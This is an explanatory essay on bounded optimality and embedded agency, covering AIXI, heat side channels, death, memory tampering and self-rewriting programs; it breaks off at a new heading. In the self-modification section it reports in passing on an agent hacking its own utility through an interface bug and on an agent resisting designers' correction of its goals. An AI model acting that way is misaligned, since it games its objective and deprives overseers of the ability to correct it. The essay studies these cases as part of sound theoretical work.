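# Bounded optimality and the Cartesian split between agent and environment

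## Bounded optimality and embedded agents: the two ideas

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents that have limited computing power. An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess computer, a mail-sorting machine or a robot. It is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, formally defined the idea and proposed it as a foundation for artificial intelligence.

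Embedded agency is a newer subject and concerns a different problem. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is made of the same stuff as everything around it, it is smaller than the whole world, and events in the world can change it. Every real agent is embedded, but most theories of rational choice describe the agent as if it were outside the world. Bounded optimality also treats the machine and the environment as separate. Whether it can still serve as a standard for embedded agents depends on exactly what its definition requires.

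### Why programs replace actions

In the classical account of rational choice, which Russell and Subramanian call perfect rationality, an agent should at every moment take the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The account leaves out the time the agent needs to compute the best action, during which the situation may change. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments.

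They considered two ways of fixing the classical account and rejected both. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. This is little use if the right action may arrive 10^50 times too late, as in their example of a chess program. A "metalevel rational" agent accounts for the resources that thinking uses and looks for the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But deciding which computations to perform is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) concluded that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because there is no answer to what one should do when one cannot calculate what to do. One can only ask how to configure the system so that it does best on average.

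So Russell and Subramanian chose to optimize programs instead of individual actions or computations. A designer controls the program, and the program produces both. The designer should therefore compare whole programs by the results of running them, including the effects of every delay.

Chess shows the difference between following a correct rule and behaving well. Suppose the environment consists of games against human grandmasters under tournament rules, and the machine is an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational player would choose moves that maximize its expected points. A program that searches the game tree to the end and picks the minimax move, the one that holds up best against the strongest replies, is easy to write. Its rule for choosing moves is correct, but its score depends on how it actually plays, and it loses because its clock runs out while it is still searching.

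Now give the computer eight megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is 2^26 bits, each of which is either 0 or 1, so *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* puts the number of possible programs at 2^(2^26), a number with about twenty million digits. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. The list is finite all the same, and a finite list of scores always has a highest entry, so at least one of these programs has the best expected result under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal for this machine. This is the chief attraction of the standard: some program always meets it, whereas perfect rationality asks for behaviour that no program on the machine can produce. (Finding the program is another matter. Russell and Subramanian remarked that they were "not yet ready to announce" it.)

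### The definition

At each time step in the formal model, the agent receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver, and issues an action. The action may be null, for instance while the program is still computing.

The environment, E, is a set of states with a starting state and two rules. One rule determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The other determines what the agent perceives in each state, which may be much less than the full state. Russell and Subramanian assume deterministic environments and discrete time to keep the exposition short, but none of their results depends significantly on these assumptions.

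An agent function is a mapping from percept histories to actions. It is a complete description of what an agent does in response to every possible run of experience, and contains nothing about how the agent does it. The "how" comes from a machine and a program. The machine, M, is a fixed interpreter that runs the program for one time step. (Russell and Subramanian also call it the architecture.) It takes the program, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action:

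M(l, internal state, percept) = (new internal state, action)

Here l is the agent program, which the designer chooses from L_M, the finite set of all programs that M can run. Running l on M produces exactly one agent function, written Agent(l, M). A program that reaches the same decisions as another but takes twice as long acts at different moments, so it has a different agent function. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible on M if some program in L_M produces it, and many agent functions are not feasible. They distinguish feasibility, which requires the right output on time, from computability, which requires only that some program eventually return it.

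That leaves the scoring. A utility function, U, assigns a number to each complete history of the environment's states. It belongs to the designer, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. The designer may also be unsure which environment the agent will meet, and so supplies a probability distribution p over a set of environments, **E**. This distribution is the designer's prior. The value of a program is then its expected utility:

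V(l, M, **E**) = the sum, over every E in **E**, of p(E) × U(the history that l produces when it runs on M in E)

With these pieces both standards fit on a line. The term "argmax" means the item for which a quantity is largest.

Perfect rationality: f_opt = argmax, over all agent functions f, of V(f, **E**)

Bounded optimality: l_opt = argmax, over all programs l in L_M, of V(l, M, **E**)

The machine appears only in the second formula, where it determines what the candidates are and how each one behaves.

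Russell and Subramanian's paper illustrates the consequences with a small example. An agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best recommendation it has so far. The 7-second procedure yields the best action, but it finishes in time with probability only 0.3, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the agent runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it gets 0.2 when the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7, which has probability 0.5, and 0.5 when it falls later, which has probability 0.3. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program does better.

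The 5-second procedure alone also scores 0.25, so the best program need not be unique. Russell allows for this in *Defining Intelligence*, saying that there may be a small class of equivalent best programs. Ordering the work well can also improve performance on the same hardware. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that must route each letter before the next one arrives. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks outperformed the best single network by about 7%.

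### Agents outside the world and inside it

The mail sorter is easy to picture as a box with letters going in and routing decisions coming out. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what happens to theories of rational agency when an agent can't be pictured this way. They explain the problem with two characters.

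Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game acts as a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, and may experiment to find out. But he never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, and he can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible.

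Alexei's situation illustrates the Cartesian split, the assumption that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through percepts and actions. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances, so Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a dualistic agent adapts its actions to what it perceives, but has a fixed policy (its rule for choosing actions) that no event in the environment can overwrite.

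Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She cannot stand outside it and try different actions as inputs to a function, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. She will make only one choice, so it is unclear what it means for that choice to be better than the ones she did not make. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of it in her head. This undermines the usual Bayesian method, in which a reasoner starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one such hypothesis. She can change herself, for better or worse, and might damage her goals in the process. She is also made of parts, some of which may start working against her.

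From this comparison, Demski and Garrabrant identify four features of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those of the environment. These features overlap, and Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating them as a partition. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts to rearrange. A world much larger than the agent also has room for copies of it, and if there are copies, it is no longer obvious where the agent's output channel is.

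They also divide the subject into four problems, again with overlaps:

- Decision theory: how an agent can choose between actions when its choice is itself part of the world.
- Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world that is too large to fit inside it.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, and still have its goals respected.
- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can keep its own parts from pursuing conflicting goals.

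Theorists have mostly studied agents like Alexei. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, researchers usually treat the agent and environment as separate. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) observe in *The World Is Bigger!* that researchers typically leave embeddedness out when they define the problem.

The standard theoretical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. It gives each program that could be generating its experience a starting weight of 2^(−length), so simpler worlds count for more, and drops the programs whose output does not match what it has observed. It then plans ahead, averaging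 over the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher average reward over all computable environments under those weights, though some may do better in particular environments. AIXI requires unlimited computation, so no computer can run it exactly, and the algorithms that approach it in the limit are impractical. Because AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself, none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

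Hutter's AIXI assumes unlimited computation, whereas Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality includes computational limits in its definition of an optimal agent. Both theories treat the agent as separate from its environment.

### An older meaning of "embedded"

In the literature of the 1990s, "embedded" was used for something else. The FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* defines an embedded computer as one that forms an integral part of a device and serves specific functions in it. A processor inside a washing machine is embedded in this sense, whether or not anyone's theory of it allows for water reaching the circuit board. Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), had robots and similar control systems in mind. Their model makes the Cartesian split, treating the physical environment and the agent as two automata,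 each of which changes in response to signals from the other. Even in 2012, Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI a theory of an agent "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", although AIXI is a clear example of an agent that is not embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense.

Whether bounded optimality can cope with embedded agents in the newer sense depends on two questions. The first is whether the definition describes them. For a physical agent that rewrites itself, acquires hardware or meets its own copies, we would need to say which part of the situation is M, which is l and which is E, without distorting the case. The second is whether the definition helps anyone understand such agents. Demski and Garrabrant set a demanding test for this, because they feel that AIXI lets them understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand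 Emmy in the same way. A standard can pick out the best program without providing that understanding. The eight-megabyte chess computer certainly has a best program, but proving that one exists doesn't explain how that program chooses its moves.

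## What the definition keeps apart

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent as a physical entity that one wishes to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. They introduce the Cartesian split when they turn this view into definitions, and the definitions show exactly where it lies.

Write x_t for the state of the world at time t, i_t for the internal state of the program, o_t for the percept and a_t for the action. One time step of the model consists of three calculations:

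o_t = f_p(x_t)

(i_(t+1), a_t) = M(l, i_t, o_t)

x_(t+1) = f_e(a_t, x_t)

Here f_p and f_e are the environment's two rules, for what the agent perceives and for what happens next, and M is the machine. The brackets on the right-hand side contain everything that each result can depend on, so one can read the separations off them:

- World states and internal states belong to separate sets, which Russell and Subramanian call **X** and **I**. They never use the word "disjoint", but they treat the sets that way. A complete description of the world at time t leaves out whatever is in the agent's memory.
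- The agent affects the world only through its actions. The world also changes by itself, but f_e takes only a_t and x_t, so nothing else that happens inside the machine during a step can make a difference to it.
- The world affects the agent only through percepts. M takes o_t and has no other access to x_t.
- M is a "fixed interpreter", the same function at every step. The program l is also constant. It appears inside the brackets and never among the results, so no event can alter it.
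- Utility depends on the history of world states alone, and Russell and Subramanian place U outside both the agent and the environment. A designer who cared about wear on the processor could not express this in U unless the wear showed up in the world.

These conditions cover part of what makes Alexei, the video-game player, a dualistic agent. But Demski and Garrabrant also suppose that Alexei is never uncertain about logical facts, such as which pixels a given game will produce from given button presses. A bounded-optimal program does not have this certainty. It may be far smaller than its environment and may run for a long time without working out what follows from what it has observed.

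### Computation takes time

In this model, the rule f_e updates the world at every step, whether or not the agent's program has reached a decision. If it has not, the machine issues a null action or repeats the previous one. Russell and Subramanian attribute such delays to the physical properties of the machine, which can execute only a finite number of instructions in one step. They also point out that the action following a percept may be a response to something the agent perceived much earlier and has only now finished thinking about.

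Other theories that split agent from environment usually ignore the time computation takes. In AIXI's model, agent and environment take turns, and the environment's next turn comes only after the agent has acted, however much computation that required. Orseau and Ring (2012) remark in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent actually built to this design would compute forever and never act. Russell and Subramanian similarly contrast bounded optimality with optimal control theory, which treats a controller as an essentially instantaneous implementation of the best agent function. Their definition therefore drops the Cartesian assumption that computation takes no time and keeps the other Cartesian assumptions.

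The definition also makes no assumption about what the program believes. Russell and Subramanian judge agents by their behaviour and leave open whether an agent has any thoughts. A program in L_M may contain a theory of how processors overheat, or a map of the room that shows a computer on the desk and labels it as the one running this program. M runs it like any other program, and if it has the highest expected utility, it is bounded-optimal. AIXI's definition, by contrast, fixes how it reasons, and all of its hypotheses describe a world that receives its actions from outside. In bounded optimality, the split lies in how the designer scores programs, and a program's own beliefs may contradict it.

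### Programs that behave alike score alike

Given these separations, it is easy to prove that two programs with the same agent function on M have the same value in every environment.

Suppose that l1 and l2 both produce the agent function f, and run each of them in its own copy of an environment E. Both copies start in the same state, so both programs receive the same percept. Since they share an agent function, they issue the same action. The rule f_e then takes the same action and the same old state, and so produces the same new state. This repeats at every step, and the two histories of world states never diverge. U depends on nothing except that history, so:

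V(l1, M, E) = U(the history that f produces in E) = V(l2, M, E)

This holds for each environment, so it also holds for any average over environments, whatever the designer's prior. If the environment involves chance, the two programs produce each history with the same probability, so the conclusion is the same. The machine affects value only through the agent function, so an old computer and a new one that issue the same actions at the same moments have equal value.

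For many purposes this is what a designer wants. The result of a chess game depends on the moves and the clock, so a program shouldn't score higher for having elegant code. But a real computer also draws power, warms the room, makes noise and wears out. Orseau and Ring observe that an embedded agent cannot perform any computation without affecting its environment. If some of those effects matter, programs that issue identical actions can deserve different scores.

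### The Heating Up game

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a game he devised in which an agent faces a box containing ten prizes. The action P takes one prize, which is all the box is supposed to allow. The action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to perform it the agent must reverse a hash. This means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output, which takes a great deal of computation, although running the function forwards is quick. The box also contains a thermometer. If it detects too much heat coming from the agent, the box destroys itself and all the prizes, so the agent gets 0 whichever action it takes.

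Soares was criticizing a different standard, the universal measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. That measure adds up the rewards an agent would earn in all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. It treats an agent as just a function from observations to actions, so computation takes no time or other resources, and no environment in the collection corresponds to the game. Bounded optimality should do better, since its machine takes time to reverse a hash. The definition would deal correctly with a box that was due to lock itself after a minute, but not with heat.

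One program could idle for 99 steps and then take P. Another program for the same machine could spend 99 steps multiplying large numbers, throw away the results and then take P. If idling keeps the machine cool and 50 steps of uninterrupted work are enough to set off the thermometer, the idle program scores 1 in the game and the busy program scores 0. But both programs issue 99 null actions followed by P, whatever they perceive, so their agent functions are identical. By the result just proved, they have the same value in every environment that the definition allows. So no choice of **X**, f_e, f_p and U can represent the game as long as the programs' actions stay the same.

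A designer can't reliably estimate heat from delay by making the temperature in the model rise with every null action, because the same two programs delay for equally long but only one of them heats the machine.

The mistake can also change which program wins. Suppose that the machine is able to reverse the hash, and that it cools down quickly when it pauses. Compare four programs, first in a model of the game that leaves heat out and then in the game itself:

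| What the program does | Value in a model without heat | Prizes in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Idles for 99 steps, then takes P | 1 | 1 |
| Computes uselessly for 99 steps, then takes P | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses the hash without a break, then takes X | 10 | 0 |
| Reverses the hash with pauses to cool down, then takes X | 10 | 10 |

In the model, the program that pauses scores no higher than the one that works without a break. If the designer adds even a slight penalty for delay, the program that never pauses scores higher, although it would get nothing in the game. Soares notes that whether a program can reverse the hash and stay cool depends on the particular environment and the agent's particular hardware. A machine-dependent standard ought to handle that question well, but M, as Russell and Subramanian use it, represents the hardware's speed and memory and leaves out its temperature.

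### Adding a channel for heat

An obvious repair is to treat heat as one more input or output. A commenter called benjyhirsch suggested something like this on the forum LessWrong, in reply to *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, the post in which Soares, writing as So8res (2015), announced his report. The computer would have sensors that measure the heat from its own hardware, and their readings would be added to its observations. The agent could then learn from experience which of its actions go with which readings, as it learns everything else.

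In Russell and Subramanian's model, adding a new percept is not enough to let an agent sense its processor's heat. The percept o_t depends only on the world state x_t, so a sensor can report the temperature only if x_t includes it. That state changes only in response to a_t and x_t. The processor's heat must therefore be part of the action a_t before it can affect a percept or trigger the thermometer in the box.

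M can do this if each action is a pair consisting of what the program chose and how much heat the machine gave off during the step. The program chooses only the first part. M executes the instructions, so it can return the second part as a number that depends on how many it executed. The idle program now produces 99 cool null actions and the busy program 99 hot ones, so their agent functions differ and the equal-value result no longer applies. The environment can track the accumulated heat and destroy the prizes when the heat gets too high. The definition then picks the right program, the one that pauses, because it has the highest value of the programs in L_M, even if it has no thermometer or theory of heat.

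Soares accepted that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might succeed at the game if someone gave it a heat channel. But he thought AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing time and the length of the programs it considers, almost certainly would not, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. AIXItl's definition prescribes its computation, whereas Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality compares programs that compute a great deal with programs that compute very little, so computing less is an option from the start. Another commenter, Pentashagon, described a machine that has side effects on its surroundings when it runs. Soares agreed that choosing an algorithm for such a machine is one way to study embedded agents, and said that the big open question was which distribution of environments to use for rating the algorithms.

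The repair works only if the designer knows about the leak, because someone has to add heat to the actions and write a rule for what it does. Computers leak in ways their designers do not expect. In the comments on *How to disentangle the past and the future*, a LessWrong post about memory, one reader recalls networking equipment whose makers had connected the activity lights directly to the data lines, so anyone who could see the lights could read the traffic. A designer listing the equipment's actions would probably have included "light on" and "light off" but treated them as decoration.

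The environment can also affect the agent through channels the designer did not model. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. In the terms of the 1995 definition, the tracks had become a source of percepts that nobody had listed. A program that scored well on the designer's model would not necessarily have done well on the physical hardware.

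A designer could try to account for unknown outward leaks by making M output its entire internal state at every step. The environment could then respond to anything that happens in the machine's memory. If the environment can also read the source code, M would have to output l as well. Any two programs whose internal states differ would then have different agent functions, so the equal-value result would be almost trivial. The designer would still have to specify how the environment responds to all this information, which is unknown when the leak is unknown. The change also wouldn't give the environment any new way to affect the machine.

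### Death

Orseau and Ring raise a more drastic objection. They argue that the agent is immortal because Russell and Subramanian separate it from its environment. This is true of the model, since M runs at every time step forever and nothing in the world can stop it. But in the case of death, this does not have to lead to wrong scores.

One can represent a dead agent as an agent whose actions no longer matter. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) did this for AIXI and related agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define a death-state as a trap in which the agent receives the same percept at every later step, whatever it does. They compare this with a more literal definition, in which the percepts stop and the agent therefore takes no further actions. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximizes reward, provided that the reward in the death-state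 is 0. To prove this, they take any environment in which percepts may stop and transfer the probability of stopping to a special death percept with a reward of 0. This adds nothing to the expected total reward, so every policy has the same value as before.

The same device works in the 1995 model. We can include world states in which f_e gives the same result for every action and which lead only to other states of that kind. If an anvil falls on the mail sorter, the world enters such a state. In the formalism, M still issues routing decisions, but letters pile up as they would if the machine were destroyed. U depends only on the letters, so the score is right. Together with the heat channel, this also covers a processor that burns itself out.

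Bounded optimality avoids a difficulty that Martin and colleagues found in AIXI. If death implicitly gives a reward of 0, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death when its rewards are all non-negative, but will seek death as soon as it can when they are all negative. Subtracting a constant from every reward, which normally makes no difference to what an agent does, can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Such a shift has no effect under the 1995 definition, because U scores the whole history of the world, including everything that happens after the agent is gone. The designer decides how bad a pile of unsorted letters is, and adding a constant to U changes every program's score equally.

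Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive, whatever the true danger, because all of its experience comes from times when it did survive. A bounded-optimal program need not learn about the danger of dying from its own experience. The designer's prior can include environments with falling anvils, where programs that walk under them score badly, so a cautious program can score highest without having learned anything about anvils.

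### Tampering with memory

Damage short of death is harder to model. Examples in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* include heat that causes errors in an agent's working memory and a cosmic ray that flips some of its bits. Such an event leaves the agent with a different internal state from the one its program produced. A trap in which actions don't matter is the wrong model for this, because the agent is still running and its actions still count.

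The equations cannot represent a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the agent's memory. The new internal state i_(t+1) depends only on l, i_t and o_t, so the state of the world can influence it only through the percept. An ordinary percept cannot represent the flip, because the program determines how a percept affects the internal state. If the agent perceives "bit 40 is now 0", a program that ignores the message keeps its old bit 40, whereas a cosmic ray changes the bit whatever the program is.

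The designer can't imitate the damage correctly for every program by having the world garble the agent's actions after the ray strikes, because the effect of the damage depends on the program. A program that stores every bit in three places and takes a majority vote whenever it reads one would behave the same after a single bit flipped, while a program that stores each bit once might go badly wrong. To garble the actions correctly, f_e would have to depend on which program was running and what was in its memory, but it receives only a_t and x_t.

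This again affects which program scores highest. In a model without tampering, the majority vote wastes time and space, and a lead shield around the computer has no benefit. If these precautions carry any penalty, a program that takes them scores below an otherwise identical program that does not. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* makes a similar complaint about AIXItl, which wouldn't pay a penny to keep a cosmic ray away from its own code because it assumes that it will go on acting like AIXItl. A bounded-optimal program might understand cosmic rays perfectly well, but a designer using the 1995 definition would still have no reason to prefer it for that.

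One way to force tampering into the formalism, similar to the trick with heat, is to redefine M so that certain inputs overwrite the internal state whatever program is running. M would still be a fixed function with the right inputs and outputs. But the overwriting inputs would no longer be percepts in any ordinary sense, and the environment would have direct access to the agent's memory. This gives up the separation between **X** and **I** while keeping the notation.

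Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* changes the framework in this direction to study tampering. In their model, whatever the environment outputs becomes the agent's next memory state. This state normally contains a record of the agent's past actions and observations, but the environment may have forged it. The agent can detect a forgery if the record contains an action it would never have taken in those circumstances. But the environment can also let the record grow for a while, cut it back to an earlier point, change the last observation and carry on from there. The agent can't detect this kind of forgery, because every action in the record is still one it would have taken.

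They also describe a simple environment that reverses the usual ranking of agents. The agent can go left or right. The environment records the agent's second move and from then on gives a reward of 1 for the other move and 0 for repeating the recorded one. After every move that gets no reward, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same content. A deterministic agent with the same memory makes the same move, so it repeats the recorded move forever and gets no reward. An agent that flips a coin gets an average reward of 1/2 per step.

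The 1995 definition requires the agent's memory to be out of the environment's reach. Under that condition, a deterministic program playing the same game can remember that it went left and earned nothing, then go right and earn 1 at every step from then on. A designer who applied the definition to this game would therefore choose that program over the coin flipper, even though it earns nothing once the environment can reset its memory, while the coin flipper still earns half the maximum.

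A partial remedy is to move memory out of the machine and into the world's state, as a notebook or disk that the agent writes to through actions and reads through percepts. Since the disk belongs to **X**, f_e can corrupt it, and programs that keep backups will then score higher under the definition. This is a realistic picture of many agents. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the environment can serve as external memory for reinforcement learning agents, even when they do not intentionally use it that way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a similar division for agents at risk of tampering, with a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor modify and a larger vulnerable one.

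But some memory has to stay inside the agent. As a commenter on *How to disentangle the past and the future* points out, an agent that acts on something it has read must either read and act in a single operation or store what it read. A bounded agent needs memory even more, because M executes only a limited number of instructions per step, so any longer computation has to keep its intermediate results in i_t. The definition treats these results and the program, l, as safe from the environment, although on a real computer both are bits in memory that a cosmic ray can flip.

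## Programs that rewrite themselves

The 1995 equations hold the program l constant, but a real program can overwrite its own code as easily as any other data in memory. People use "self-modification" for several different events. A mail sorter might replace its routine for reading addresses with a faster one it worked out itself. A technician or a cosmic ray might change the sorter's code from outside, which calls for a model in which the environment can reach the code. Or the sorter might acquire more memory, which changes the machine M. The 1995 definition already covers the simplest case, in which the sorter rewrites its own code while M stays the same and nothing else touches its memory.

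### A rewriting program is still one program

An agent can rewrite its own code even though l is constant, because the internal state can contain code. Suppose l is a short loader that runs the code stored in i_t at every step. That code can write different code into i_(t+1), which the loader runs next. Nearly everything that determines the agent's behaviour can change in this way while l and M stay the same. Some machines don't need the loader. Russell and Subramanian let the initial internal state depend on the program, so i_0 can be a copy of l. M can then execute the copy instead of the original, much as an ordinary computer executes a program that it has loaded into memory.

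Rewriting therefore adds no new agent functions. The sorter's initial code and the percepts it has received since determine its code at any later time, and so its actions. Its behavior over the whole run, including any rewrites, is one mapping from percept histories to actions. That mapping was already feasible on M, so the argmax already ranges over it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat learning in the same way. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how good each action is in each state and revises its estimates with experience. It may later choose a different action in the same state, but it follows a single policy from histories to actions throughout, so Everitt and colleagues do not count it as modifying its policy.

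Rewriting can still help, because memory is limited. Suppose a sorter with eight megabytes of memory handles printed addresses for its first year and handwritten ones after that, and a good routine for either takes five megabytes. No program can hold both routines. But a program with the routine for print and a megabyte of learning code might learn to read handwriting once handwritten addresses start arriving, and overwrite the old routine with the new one. If this program works better than any other that fits in memory, it is bounded-optimal.

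Russell and Subramanian left agents of this kind for future work. In their own study of learning, the learning algorithm was outside the agent and did not run on M, so its computing time was not counted. It learned decision procedures from training episodes, estimated their quality and assembled a program from them. They proved that this program's value is probably within ε + 2ε_q of the best, where ε bounds the error in the learned procedures and ε_q the error in the quality estimates. For an agent that learns by itself, they expected that a program that was too small might have no largely stable best configuration. It would have to plan over a shorter term and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". The code in the internal state becomes obsolete, but the program that the designer chose at the start, which produces all the replacements, can still be the best choice.

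Orseau and Ring also thought it reasonable to read the definition as including programs that modify themselves, although it does not say so explicitly. They wrote this reading out as an equation. Let π_t be the agent's code at step t, h the history of actions and observations so far, and h′ the same history extended by the next action and observation. Then:

V(π_t, h) = the sum, over every a_t and π_(t+1), of π_t(a_t, π_(t+1) | o_(t−1)) × the sum, over every o_t, of ρ(o_t | h, a_t) × [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_(t+1), h′)]

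The code π_t receives the latest observation and outputs an action together with its own successor. It may choose at random, so the equation weights each pair of action and successor by its probability. The environment, ρ, responds to the action with a new observation. The equation adds the utility u for that step, multiplied by a weight γ_t, to the successor's value from then on. The code must produce its output within a fixed number of computation steps and fit, along with its working memory, into a fixed number of bits. If it exceeds either limit, the model substitutes a default output.

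The code receives only one observation at a time, so it can keep information only by writing it into its successor. π_t therefore serves the same purpose as the internal state i_t in the 1995 model. The optimal agent is the initial code π_1 with the highest value. π_2 and π_3 are not optimized separately, but a poor successor lowers the value of the code that produced it. This version of Orseau and Ring's agent keeps the Cartesian split because ρ depends on actions and observations but not on the code.

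### When the option to rewrite is harmless

A program that can improve itself can also ruin itself. Everitt and colleagues asked when a perfectly rational agent would do so. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world and the name of the policy it will use at the next step. The names might be all possible computer programs. The agent can switch to any named policy at any time, and switching has no other effect. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent by its original utility function and by what its later versions actually do. They compare three ways in which it might value the future:

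- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns the maximum. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1, after which it has no reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one, so it may damage itself by accident.
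- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts that whichever policy it installs will really be in control. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy it goes on to install acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

The 1995 definition scores programs the same way Everitt and colleagues score agents. U stays the same however the program changes its own goals, and the history that U evaluates includes the results of every rewrite. A chess program that sets its internal utility to 1 and then loses its games therefore gets a low score.

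The theorem is less useful for an agent with limited computing power. Thinking uses no time or memory in this model, and there is always an optimal policy that never rewrites itself, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. The mail sorter rewrites itself to save memory, which a perfectly rational agent has no reason to do. Everitt and colleagues also point out that preserving the original goals is not always desirable. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The 1995 definition has the same risk, because it ranks programs by U even when U is wrong.

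### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use this model but make the agent imperfect. They assume that the agent discounts the future, so utility that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The agent can receive at most 1 unit of utility per step, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1−γ). They then ask how much of the value still available at step t the agent could lose in the worst case, measuring the loss from step t.

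| Imperfection | What is slightly wrong | Worst-case loss at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimization | The agent's choices fall short of the best expected value by up to ε | ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1−γ) |
| Wrong utility function | The utility of a step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) |
| Wrong beliefs | The probabilities of percepts are off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) |
| Impatience | The agent discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the agent's discount factor and the correct one |

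Only the loss from imperfect optimization grows with t, and it grows exponentially. Agents with the other imperfections optimize perfectly for slightly wrong goals or beliefs, so they never install a successor that looks worse to them. (Tětek and colleagues also corrected the theorem about realistic agents, which holds with probability 1 but not in every possible case.)

The growth comes from discounting. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much at the start, so an agent whose error at the start is at most ε can have a much larger loss later. If γ = 0.99, which makes the maximum value 100, and ε = 1, the worst-case loss is about 2.7 after 100 steps, 7.5 after 200, 20 after 300 and 56 after 400. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. Their agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and keeps replacing its policy with the next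 in a sequence. With these numbers, the policies take the better action for the first 459 steps and the worse one forever after. The agent's loss is slightly less than 1 out of 100 when measured from the start, but the full 100 when measured from step 460.

A program with a step counter could behave exactly like the self-modifying agent without rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues' comparison excludes such a program because they assume that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of optimal in every situation. The self-modifying agent meets that standard at the start, but its successors may not.

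Their agents are bounded in a different sense from Russell and Subramanian's. An ε-optimizer may make any errors that lower its value by no more than ε relative to the best possible policy. A bounded-optimal program may fall much further short of that policy, but no other program on its machine has a higher value. In the example, the simpler program, which always takes the good action, earns 100, and the one that deteriorates earns about 99. On any machine that can run the simpler program, the deteriorating one is not bounded-optimal, however small the difference.

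A bounded-optimal program can still get worse with time if preventing this would lose more utility than it would save. How much the later losses count depends on the utility function U. Tětek and colleagues suggest that designers may discount the future only because optimizing over the long term is too hard to compute. The 1995 definition does not require the program to compute U, so a designer who cares about an agent's whole working life can weight all of it equally, though this may make the best program harder to find.

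### Trust in successors

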